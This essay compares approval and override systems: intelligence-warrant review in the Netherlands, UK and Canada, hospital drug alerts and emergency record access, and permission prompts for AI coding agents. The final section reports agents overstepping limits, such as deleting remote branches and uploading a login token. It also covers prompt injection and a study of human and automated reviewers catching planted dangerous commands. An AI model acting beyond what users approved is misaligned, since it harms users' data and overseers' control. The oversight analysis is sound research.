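The Dutch review body is the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a three-member board that began work in May 2018. Two members come from the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. The board rules on requests from the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD) to hack computers, intercept communications and use other intrusive powers. In its annual report for 2025, the TIB lists five requirements. The power must be necessary, its harm must be proportionate to its purpose, no milder power would suffice, the service must target it as narrowly as possible, and the request must meet the law's formal demands. If the board finds that the minister's permission does not meet these requirements, the service may not use the power.

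According to the TIB's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2018), a letter to parliament, the board bases its decision on the written request but can also question the service or ask for a presentation. Most permissions last three months, and the board reviews every renewal. A renewal request must state what the power has yielded so far, so the board learns whether the searches it approved found anything, which the Utah judges seldom learn.

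| Period | Requests | Found unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to March 2019 | 2,159 | AIVD 4.5%, MIVD 5.8% |
| April 2019 to March 2020 | 2,355 | AIVD 1.7%, MIVD 3.1% |
| April to December 2020 | 2,165 | AIVD 1.9%, MIVD 8.1% |
| 2021 | 3,071 | AIVD 3.3% |
| 2022 | 2,902 | slightly under 4.4% |
| 2023 | 3,383 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 4,445 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 4.5% |

In its first year the TIB found a falling share of the AIVD's requests unlawful, which it credited partly to better reasoning and fewer avoidable mistakes. The share kept falling the next year, although the TIB warned that this didn't mean everything had gone well. In 2022 the TIB praised both services for better requests, yet it found a larger share unlawful than in 2019–20. It had noted in 2021 that requests were getting longer and technically more complex every year.

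Proportionality was a ground for more than half of the 206 refusals in 2025. The services often wanted to use their powers on "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat themselves but may hold information about someone who does. Over a quarter of the AIVD's refusals and about 15% of the MIVD's were avoidable, for example because the request left out a safeguard or the results of earlier use of the power. The board links this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

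In nearly 70% of the refused cases, the service revised its request and the board approved it, sometimes because the service had agreed to use the power in fewer cases. The remaining 60 requests, 1.3% of the total or about one a week, are those that the services didn't resubmit or that the board refused more than once. One early refusal concerned a plan to hack a company and download information about millions of its clients. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the service had not adequately justified the request and that the board considered the hack disproportionate.

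### The complaint about speed and the temporary law

The services soon complained. DutchNews.nl's *Security services unhappy with ‘assertive’ new regulator* (2019) reports that sources told a Dutch newspaper the board was too assertive and was hampering their work. The board's chair, Mariette Moussault, replied that the services had to accept limits.

The board decides about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. In an emergency, the minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once, with the board ruling afterwards. The services used this route for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. It seems unlikely that the board's own reading time was the main cause of delay, but a service also needs time to write the request and get it past its own lawyers and the ministry, and a stricter board makes that stage longer.

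Ministers sided with the services. Bruins Slot (2022), then the interior minister, told parliament that a temporary law was necessary because of the growing threat from countries with offensive cyber programmes and the "operational bottlenecks" in investigating them. The law took effect in July 2024. For some powers, it replaced the TIB's binding review before an operation with binding supervision by a second body, the CTIVD, during and after the operation. It also let ministers appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

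Bert Hubert, the board's technical member, had resigned over the bill in September 2022. He wrote in *On my resignation as regulator of the Dutch intelligence and security services* that the bill would mostly eliminate his role, which was to analyse technical risks. His main argument was that a service that needs a reviewer's approval has good reason to write short, clear requests, because it gets no permission if it overloads or confuses the reviewer. He said a supervisor that investigates operations already under way has no such protection. If it can't recruit enough computer experts, the operations continue with less supervision, and a government can weaken it by underfunding it.

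Hubert's argument holds only if the approver is willing to refuse requests it doesn't understand. An overloaded board could instead approve requests with little review, as the Utah judges may have done. But he was right to worry about capacity. In a letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) reported that the CTIVD's housing and staffing problems had delayed the law's use. Ministers waited rather than let operations proceed unsupervised, so the harm Hubert feared did not occur in that case.

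The law also means that the services no longer have to justify each customer channel separately in the exploratory phase of tapping internet cables, and in 2025 they explored more data streams, of more kinds, than before. The board had not yet seen the promised extra yield from hacking operations under the law, but thought it was too early to judge. The services invoked the law in only 70 requests in 2025.

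The possibility of appeal has slowed some reviews. The board used to tell a service briefly what was wrong, but now it has to set out every legal point in case the minister appeals. In one case it expected to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years, and an appeal might have interrupted the work. The board suggested that the service also file under the ordinary law, approved that request straight away, and then refused the original one. This may have been sensible, but it means that the year's refusals include one that did not stop an operation.

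### The British double lock

In the UK, a minister approves the most intrusive warrants and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then agree. For some police powers, a senior officer takes the minister's place. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) calls this the "double lock". The prime minister appoints the commissioners, and IPCO (2025) reported that three had been reappointed for another three years. In urgent cases, a warrant can take effect before a commissioner reviews it, and the commissioner may later approve or quash it.

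The second lock is narrower than its name suggests. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles of judicial review. A court applying those principles asks whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and properly made, and doesn't simply substitute its own. Suppose a warrant would expose the messages of 200 bystanders to find one suspect. Even if the commissioner thinks that is too many, the warrant may stand if a reasonable minister could disagree and the minister has dealt properly with the objections. The test still has some force, because British courts look harder at decisions that interfere with human rights and the Act requires commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy.

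In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 applications, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight were for warrants to hack particular devices, out of 3,036 such applications. One was for a warrant to intercept particular communications, out of 3,059, and one concerned a bulk collection of personal data. The other three were among 144 requests to keep material protected by lawyer–client privilege, which had a refusal rate of about 2%, far above the rest.

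The 13 refusals were about 0.2% of the roughly 7,200 applications in the categories where IPCO gives both the number that commissioners considered and the number they refused. They would be 0.004% of the roughly 364,000 warrants and authorisations of all kinds that IPCO counted that year, but most of those were permissions to obtain communications data, such as records of who called whom, which don't go through the double lock.

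The commissioners also asked for further information in 93 cases. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application so that a commissioner could approve it. Even if none of the 93 is also counted among the refusals, the commissioners openly challenged only about 1.5% of applications. Urgent cases matter more in the UK than in the Netherlands. Almost one in five of the device-hacking warrants that went ahead were urgent (565 of 3,028).

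The commissioners depend on the government for documents. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024. IPCO's inspectors also found that the prison service had obtained permission for intrusive surveillance even though its application didn't say where the equipment would be. The minister had reportedly been briefed orally, but that does little to help anyone who later reviews the decision using only the file.

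### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, Simon Noël, is a retired judge who works part-time. He reviews authorizations for two agencies, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). An authorization can cover a whole programme, and most last up to a year, according to *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, a blog about Canadian signals intelligence. The commissioner checks whether the reasons given by the minister, or sometimes by the director of CSIS, are reasonable, meaning justified, transparent and intelligible.

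Canada's Intelligence Commissioner received 14 authorizations in 2025, approved 13 and partly approved one, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). He also made 33 remarks, which raise concerns without blocking an authorization. The office's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 58 decisions, including one full refusal, eight partial approvals and one approval with conditions. The commissioner changed or refused 17% of the authorizations in that period.

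The partial approval of 2025 concerned lawbreaking by CSIS. Its employees and informants may commit certain offences, for instance to maintain an undercover role, if the offence belongs to a class that the minister has authorized and the commissioner has approved. The minister authorized nine classes. Noël approved the eight from earlier years and refused the new one because its justification had several gaps.

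The law forbids some acts whatever the reason, such as causing bodily harm, obstructing justice or detaining someone. The minister had only repeated that the new class excluded these acts, without working out how the limits applied to the offences in the class. An employee reading the definition couldn't be sure which acts it allowed. The minister also hadn't considered what the offences might do to institutions such as universities, the press and democratic bodies. Finally, the minister hadn't addressed a new legal theory in the file. CSIS had always accepted that it could not infringe rights under Canada's constitutional charter at all, but the new material suggested that it might do so if a court would find the infringement justified.

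The refusal prevented CSIS from using the new class. Noël told it to keep to its old reading of the charter limit unless it returned with a detailed case. Later that year he noticed that a related charter problem seemed to affect CSE, and asked the two agencies to settle on a common approach with the justice department's advice. The refusal didn't establish that the proposed offences were wrong, so a new authorization for the same acts might pass if the minister explained them better. Reasonableness review is better at catching requests that nobody has thought through than at stopping a bad plan with a well-written justification.

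In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, but didn't give Noël information about an incident in which it had kept data on Canadians for too long. He approved the request for only one year. When CSIS applied for renewal in 2025, it addressed his concerns and he approved the request. The shorter approval had penalized the omission without stopping the work, which gave CSIS a reason to be more open next time. In the next renewal, it included all its documents on a possible breach.

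But the commissioner could learn of the breach only if CSIS told him or someone else found it. He receives what the decision maker had, except cabinet confidences, the secret papers of senior ministers. Noël has objected that he can't fully judge a minister's reasons when he can't see a document the minister relied on. Approval also doesn't guarantee that an agency will follow its terms. Between 2020 and 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without first removing details about Canadians.

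### Why the refusal rates differ

| | Netherlands, 2025 | UK, 2024 | Canada, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one request | Use of a power, usually for three months | One warrant or similar application | An authorization, often for a whole programme |
| Requests reviewed | 4,615 | About 7,200 | 14 |
| Refused | 206 (4.5%) | 13 (0.2%) | 1, in part |
| Other interventions | Remarks and questions, not totalled | 93 requests for clarification | 33 remarks |

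The Dutch refusal rate is about 25 times the British one. Part of the gap comes from counting. When a Dutch request is defective, the board often issues a formal refusal and then approves a new version, and both go into the statistics. A British commissioner can ask for a correction and approve the result, leaving no refusal. If all 93 British requests for clarification counted as refusals, the Dutch rate would be only three times as high. That comparison is too kind to the British, though, because the Dutch board also asks questions before ruling and doesn't count those as refusals. (The US surveillance court's 39% for 2025 includes changes made before the final filing, so it isn't comparable with either.)

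A stricter test probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Dutch board applies its own reading of the law to proportionality and targeting, its two most common grounds for refusal. Reasonable people often disagree about proportionality, and judicial review gives a British minister more discretion on such questions. British requests may also be better. IPCO says that applications show a consistently high understanding of the law, but IPCO is also the body that approves them.

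Changes within one country are easier to interpret, since the approver and the counting rules stay mostly the same. Between 2024 and 2025 the Dutch refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 4.5%, or about 40 extra refusals at the 2025 volume. There were between 30 and just over 50 avoidable errors in 2025. These could explain the whole rise if there were few in 2024, which is plausible given the AIVD's weaker internal checks. The higher refusal rate therefore probably reflects worse requests more than a stricter board. In 2020 the military service's refusal rate jumped from 3.1% to 8.1% while the civilian service's hardly changed, which also suggests that the cause was the requests, or at least the kind of operation.

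None of the three bodies publishes a catch rate. IPCO is building a way for commissioners to flag warrants for its inspectors, which would connect approvals with later checks.

### What expertise, reasons and staff add

One Dutch refusal in 2025 suggests how technical knowledge can help a review board. The military service asked to hack a system but didn't describe the specific technical risks. The board refused because neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without that description. It knew from its own work that a hack can, for example, disrupt a computer or leave it open to other intruders. The judges in the Carter Page case had no such knowledge of their own.

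The Council of State has decided only one case. In May 2025, it overturned a refusal because the board, despite its technical expertise, had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the military service would reduce the data it collected. A technical member may understand a description better than a judge can, but the description still has to be accurate. The British commissioners get technical help from a panel of outside experts, who advise them and join some inspections but don't vote on warrants. Nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same requests, so it is hard to say whether giving technical experts a vote affects decisions.

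Published reasons have a clearer effect in Canada. Noël's decisions are published with secret passages removed, and later ones record whether the agencies have dealt with his earlier complaints. After past remarks, CSE changed its wording to tell the minister that it "will", rather than "may", collect information about Canadians incidentally. The change forbids nothing, but it makes the minister's approval better informed. Lux Ex Umbra's *Intelligence Commissioner’s 2024 annual report* (2025) found that the decisions were also slowly revealing more about CSE to outsiders. The Dutch board publishes totals and general grounds, which show how often it objects but rarely give enough detail to judge whether an objection was sound.

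Staff time per decision varies greatly. The Dutch board had 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of €2.15 million in 2025, which is less than €500 per request. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report* puts Canada's review work at 4.5 full-time posts and C$1.6 million for the 2024–25 financial year, which is roughly C$120,000 per decision. Canadian authorizations are far broader, so they should take longer. Even so, a part-time commissioner with a few full-time staff has managed to write detailed reasons and follow up on them. Wark argues in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* that the office doesn't need many people because its job is only to check that the decision makers "have got it right".

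That would be a poor argument for cutting staff at bodies that receive thousands of requests. The Dutch board hired three more advisers in 2025, which it called urgently necessary because requests were increasing and appeals require longer rulings. IPCO, by contrast, has reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners and the days they work, and its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4% to £15.31 million. Warrant applications have stayed fairly level, but renewals for undercover officers rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024, and each one requires an inspection before a commissioner can approve it. IPCO expects new software to save some time, but has had to delay part of that project to save money.

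## Hospitals: drug warnings and emergency access to patient records

Hospitals often do without a separate approver. When prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug, or a records system bars a nurse from a patient's file, the doctor or nurse can usually override the warning or block on their own authority by confirming the choice or giving a reason. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, explains why hospitals allow this. Health care grants access in case of doubt because a doctor who can't see a record may harm the patient, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as those in nuclear plants, refuse it. Since the requester is also the approver, the check works only if the warning or block makes that person think again, or if someone later examines the override.

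### What sets off a drug warning

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the drug with the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies. If the combination matches a rule, a warning interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel or change the prescription, or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

Drug warnings appear very often, and staff override most of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that in two Saudi hospitals, inpatient prescriptions set off 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered. Staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million warnings and gave no reason for 37.7%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098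 drug interaction warnings in 2020. Overrides are common elsewhere too. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) undertook the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* because numerous studies had already found frequent overrides, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that override rates can exceed 90%.

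A drug-allergy rule can set off a warning about an opioid painkiller that poses no danger to the patient. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid warnings from two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Of the recorded reactions behind the warnings, 38.2% did not involve the immune system. Many were complaints such as an upset stomach, a common side effect of opioids. A patient who once felt sick after taking morphine may therefore have an "allergy" on file that sets off a warning at every later operation.

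The override rate in Boston rose over the decade to 89.7% in 2013. Warnings based on side effects can't account for all of these overrides. If they made up the same share of warnings in 2013 and doctors overrode every one, doctors must also have overridden about 83% of the other warnings. Some of those overrides may have been sensible too, for example if the reaction was mild or long past.

### When overriding is the right decision

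Like an approval rate, a high override rate doesn't show whether anyone exercised judgment. If only five in 100 warnings should change the prescription, a doctor who judges every warning correctly overrides 95% of them, the same rate as in the two Saudi hospitals.

Telling sound overrides from dangerous ones requires reviewing patients' cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) did this for primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, the practices' software issued 24,849 warnings about drug interactions, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides by each. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction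 to drugs that raise serotonin levels.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, here the share of dangerous prescriptions that the warnings stopped. If the 496 overrides were typical, about 4,700 of the roughly 14,900 overrides were wrong. If every accepted warning was justified, the warnings stopped about 9,900 dangerous prescriptions, a catch rate of 68%. Both assumptions are shaky. The estimate would be too low if the prescribers who override the most also make the most mistakes, and too high if some prescribers accepted pointless warnings. Still, the warnings could have stopped many dangerous prescriptions even though prescribers overrode 60% of them.

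A doctor may also override a warning and still follow its advice. At the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the most common reason given for an override was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). But choosing a reason takes only a moment, and it doesn't prove that anyone later monitored the patient.

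The dangerous overrides may be concentrated in a few types of warning. In the study of two Saudi hospitals, reviewers assessed 307 warnings and found that staff were most often wrong to override those about drug allergies, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. The total override rate doesn't show this because so many of the overrides are of harmless warnings, such as those about duplicate drugs.

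### How irrelevant warnings use up attention

Useless warnings waste doctors' time. They can also make overriding a habit, as the 2026 paper on allergy warnings points out, so that doctors dismiss true warnings as well. Hospital researchers call this alert fatigue. It is a form of approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's scrutiny as requests accumulate.

Experience seldom corrects doctors' habit of overriding drug allergy warnings. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (2024) reports 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at its institution. The risk is presumably higher for patients with a known allergy, but a doctor could still override many such warnings without seeing any harm.

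Some warnings are irrelevant because they appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that reminds doctors to verify the medicines a patient takes at home. It fires if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacists have finished their part, so the doctor can't usefully act on it. Another, meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients, relies on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission, and it doesn't give the nurse any action to take.

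In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians typically said they quickly dismissed warnings that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some participants reported less fatigue from poor warnings because they had stopped relying on them. Researchers who asked only about fatigue would see this as an improvement.

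Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways attention might fail. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many warnings to sort the useful from the useless, or desensitized, so that they stop responding to a particular warning because they have seen it so often. An overloaded clinician would benefit from fewer warnings of any kind, while a desensitized one mainly needs fewer repeats.

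According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a literature review, Slight and colleagues found that British hospital nurses who received more than 20 warnings per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten, and more often said that their vigilance had dropped. But the nurses with more warnings probably also had busier shifts and saw more repeated warnings, so the comparison can't show whether the number of warnings, the workload or the repetition caused the difference.

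The same review lists three proposed remedies: ranking warnings by severity, requiring a justification only for overriding the serious ones, and using software that learns from a doctor's past responses which warnings to suppress. All three have worked well enough at single sites to seem feasible, but that is weak evidence for changing every hospital. The learning software may also learn to hide a serious warning if a doctor habitually dismisses it.

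Removing unimportant warnings may help. The Harvard practices had screened their interaction warnings to minimize unimportant ones, and prescribers accepted 40%, compared with about 8% at the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied. The difference may have other causes, because the Harvard patients were in American primary care and the others were in a Saudi hospital almost a decade later. A fair test would remove the weakest warnings from some wards but not others, then compare how staff respond to the warnings that both groups still receive.

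### Breaking the glass in Norwegian hospitals

Hospitals restrict access to patient records, usually by the employee's role and department. Since an unconscious patient may arrive on any ward, many record systems let staff open a restricted file by declaring a need, and then log the access. Security specialists call this "breaking the glass", after the pane in front of a fire alarm.

Norwegian systems have two such routes. Emergency access is for crises and tends to require extra steps, such as retyping a password or writing out a reason. "Actualization" was also supposed to be an exception, for legitimate but unforeseen work that the normal rules don't cover. Staff using it usually pick a reason from a list.

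*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the logs of a system that relied heavily on this arrangement. In March 2006, staff at a group of hospitals in Central Norway used actualization more than 295,000 times to open the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. Of the 12,258 users, 43% used it at least once, and those who did averaged about 56 uses each. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Hystad's thesis gives a figure of only 67 for emergency access in the same study, though this may refer to patients rather than uses.

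Most of this was probably ordinary work. The software granted access by department, but patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that access should instead follow the process of care. According to Hystad, Rostad recommended adding six reasons to the menu that the designers had overlooked, including referrals from other doctors, outpatient visits, questions from relatives and requests from insurers. Another was for patients registered incorrectly in the administrative system, whose records could be closed to staff even when the patient was on their ward.

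An override becomes routine when the normal rule doesn't fit the work. A nurse who has to declare a special need several times a day to do her job learns that the declaration is a formality. At Rikshospitalet, a large Oslo hospital, a third of the heaviest users of actualization did not consciously choose among the listed reasons, according to a 2008 project that Hystad cites. Of the 17 frequent users the project also interviewed, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said one gets used to it.

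### What happened when the rules changed

Norway's answer was "decision-based" access, which opens a record when someone makes a decision about the patient's care. For example, if a surgeon orders a check-up in a year's time, that order lets the doctor who does the check-up open the record when the patient returns, even if the doctor and patient have never met.

Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, introduced the new rules in October 2012. Hystad obtained its logs for August and September 2013, which recorded 33,577 exceptional accesses. Only 180 of them, about 0.5%, used the emergency route. Much of the exceptional access was for administrative work. The largest category was internal control and quality assurance, with 10,031 accesses, followed by enquiries from the patient's own clinician, with 6,733. Administrative officers used the exceptions an average of 43 times each in the two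 months, and senior doctors fewer than eight times.

The number of exceptions was nevertheless much lower than in Central Norway, at about 2.6 per user per month compared with 24 in the older study. The software was different and the two logs may record exceptions differently, but counting differences alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. The new rules may have fitted the work better. However, the hospital had also given staff wider normal access than it originally wanted, partly because they complained that the exceptions were cumbersome. Opening more records to more people reduces overrides without giving patients any more privacy.

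Staff still told Hystad that too few of the listed reasons matched their actual ones. Some felt that declaring a need made them look as if they were doing something illegal. The stated reasons are also weak evidence of what staff were doing. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 audit of four hospital trusts by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national auditor, found that the preset reasons suited the work poorly and that the software accepted any word or character as a justification, so an employee could have opened a record without giving a real reason.

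### Finding misuse in a crowded log

Some employees look at records out of curiosity. In a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, which Hystad cites, 17.6% admitted to having read a record at least once without a professional reason. In a later survey at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% did.

The log is supposed to expose these people, but its value depends on how rarely honest staff use the override. Let *s* be the share of improper accesses that go through the override, and *r* the share of proper ones that do. An entry in the override log then multiplies the odds that the access was improper by

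*s* / *r*

According to Hystad, exceptional access accounted for 17% of all record openings in the Central Norway study, so *r* was about 0.17. Even if every snooper used the override (*s* = 1), an entry in the log would raise the odds that an access was improper only about sixfold. If one access in 10,000 is improper, then at most about one log entry in 1,700 is improper. If honest staff needed the override for only one access in 1,000, the log would be far more useful, because up to one entry in 11 would be improper.

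*s* is below 1 because many snoopers don't need an override. In the Oslo survey, 51.9% of staff agreed at least somewhat that they had access to records of patients for whom they had no responsibility. Riksrevisjonen found that when one employee at the University Hospital of North Norway used actualization, the record became available to other staff through normal access for 24 hours, so a colleague could have read it out of curiosity without declaring a need.

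Checking every entry would be impractical. At one minute each, the 295,000 entries from March 2006 would take about 4,900 hours, or a month's work for some 30 people, and a minute is rarely enough to find out whether an employee had a good reason. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found by simulation that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital under the older role-based rules, and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. Some designers have proposed sending an automatic e-mail to a responsible person whenever someone breaks the glass. At the Central Norway rate, that would mean about 9,500 e-mails a day, and the recipients would soon develop alert fatigue too.

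Riksrevisjonen found that none of the four trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. The few checks they made were mostly at patients' request, and the auditors thought it was almost a matter of chance whether a hospital discovered snooping. Yet the health ministry regarded good logging and well-functioning checks as a precondition for giving staff wide access.

Later projects have tried using software for the first screening. A pilot at Oslo University Hospital, which ended in 2012, scored about 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. Of these, 150 got an especially high score, and the hospital referred 29 to the employees' managers. Hystad found this number surprisingly low compared with the surveys and suggested further study. One likely reason is that the surveys asked whether people had ever snooped, whereas the pilot covered a limited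 set of accesses. The pilot also tested only eight of the 17 suspicious patterns its designers had described, and nobody knows how many improper accesses scored just below the cut-off.

Other methods look for evidence that the employee had something to do with the patient. Software can match each access with appointments and referrals, or learn from past logs which employees usually deal with the same patients, and then flag the accesses that fit neither. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes how Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires first based its access permissions on a qualitative study and then classified the accesses in its logs. With this approach, a good explanation for an access can become part of the normal rule, so the next employee with the same need doesn't have to override anything.

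Logging also deters some staff from opening records they should read. In the 2008 survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record the access. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least somewhat that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. Staff may therefore fear the log more than its use justifies, and some of the harm falls on patients whose doctors never open the file.

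## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a language model to carry out programming tasks that a developer describes. It reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer, and it asks for permission before some of these steps. Unlike a doctor who overrides a drug warning, who is both requester and approver, the developer answers requests made by software, which can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Much of the evidence on how people answer comes from Anthropic, which makes the widely used agent Claude Code. In a study the company published in August 2026, people refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of them.

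### When an agent asks

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one to list or erase files. Developers can check the code an agent has written before they use it. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in that code. The permission prompt may be the only check on such actions.

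Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote copy of the code. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager because the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection.

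Permission prompts often show the developer a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both).

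### Approval rates and standing permissions

By Anthropic's count, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. The rate alone can't support that conclusion, because careful developers would also approve almost everything if few prompts were dangerous.

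Even the 3% that developers refuse may have little to do with danger. In a survey in August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

In Anthropic's other, more telling comparison, when Claude Code proposes a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently read the plans. But users also reject plans to ask for a different design, so much of the 39% may reflect taste. Nor does the figure show that anyone would notice a dangerous step buried in a plan.

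Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% had switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Commands that run this way produce no prompt, so they aren't counted in the 97%.

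The standing rules make the rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% harder to explain. If developers approve harmless commands in advance, the remaining prompts should be riskier and refusals more common, yet the refusal rate fell by more than half. Claude may have become better at choosing commands, or users may have become less attentive. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times.

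### The planted command

The controlled study measured the catch rate directly by planting a bad request, as federal auditors did when they sent a fake medical study to research review boards. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, judged the same commands.

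| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other cells in the table follow by subtraction. The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode failed to block, refusing only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers refused would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

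The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the testers' decline, but those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If nobody had tired, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

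With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but the source is a bigger worry. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to defend its decision to make auto mode the default. It also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, and its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic describes the planted commands only as "clearly dangerous", and it doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the study, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

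The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of the survey respondents were more likely to grant a permission there. Developers working on their own code might well catch more than 13.6%. But dangerous commands may be rarer in real work than one per session, which would make them easier to miss.

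### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No independent group appears to have repeated the study with developers on their own projects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the closest experiment, in which 113 participants with no software background supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of errands. Those who had to approve every action had a 60% catch rate, more than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

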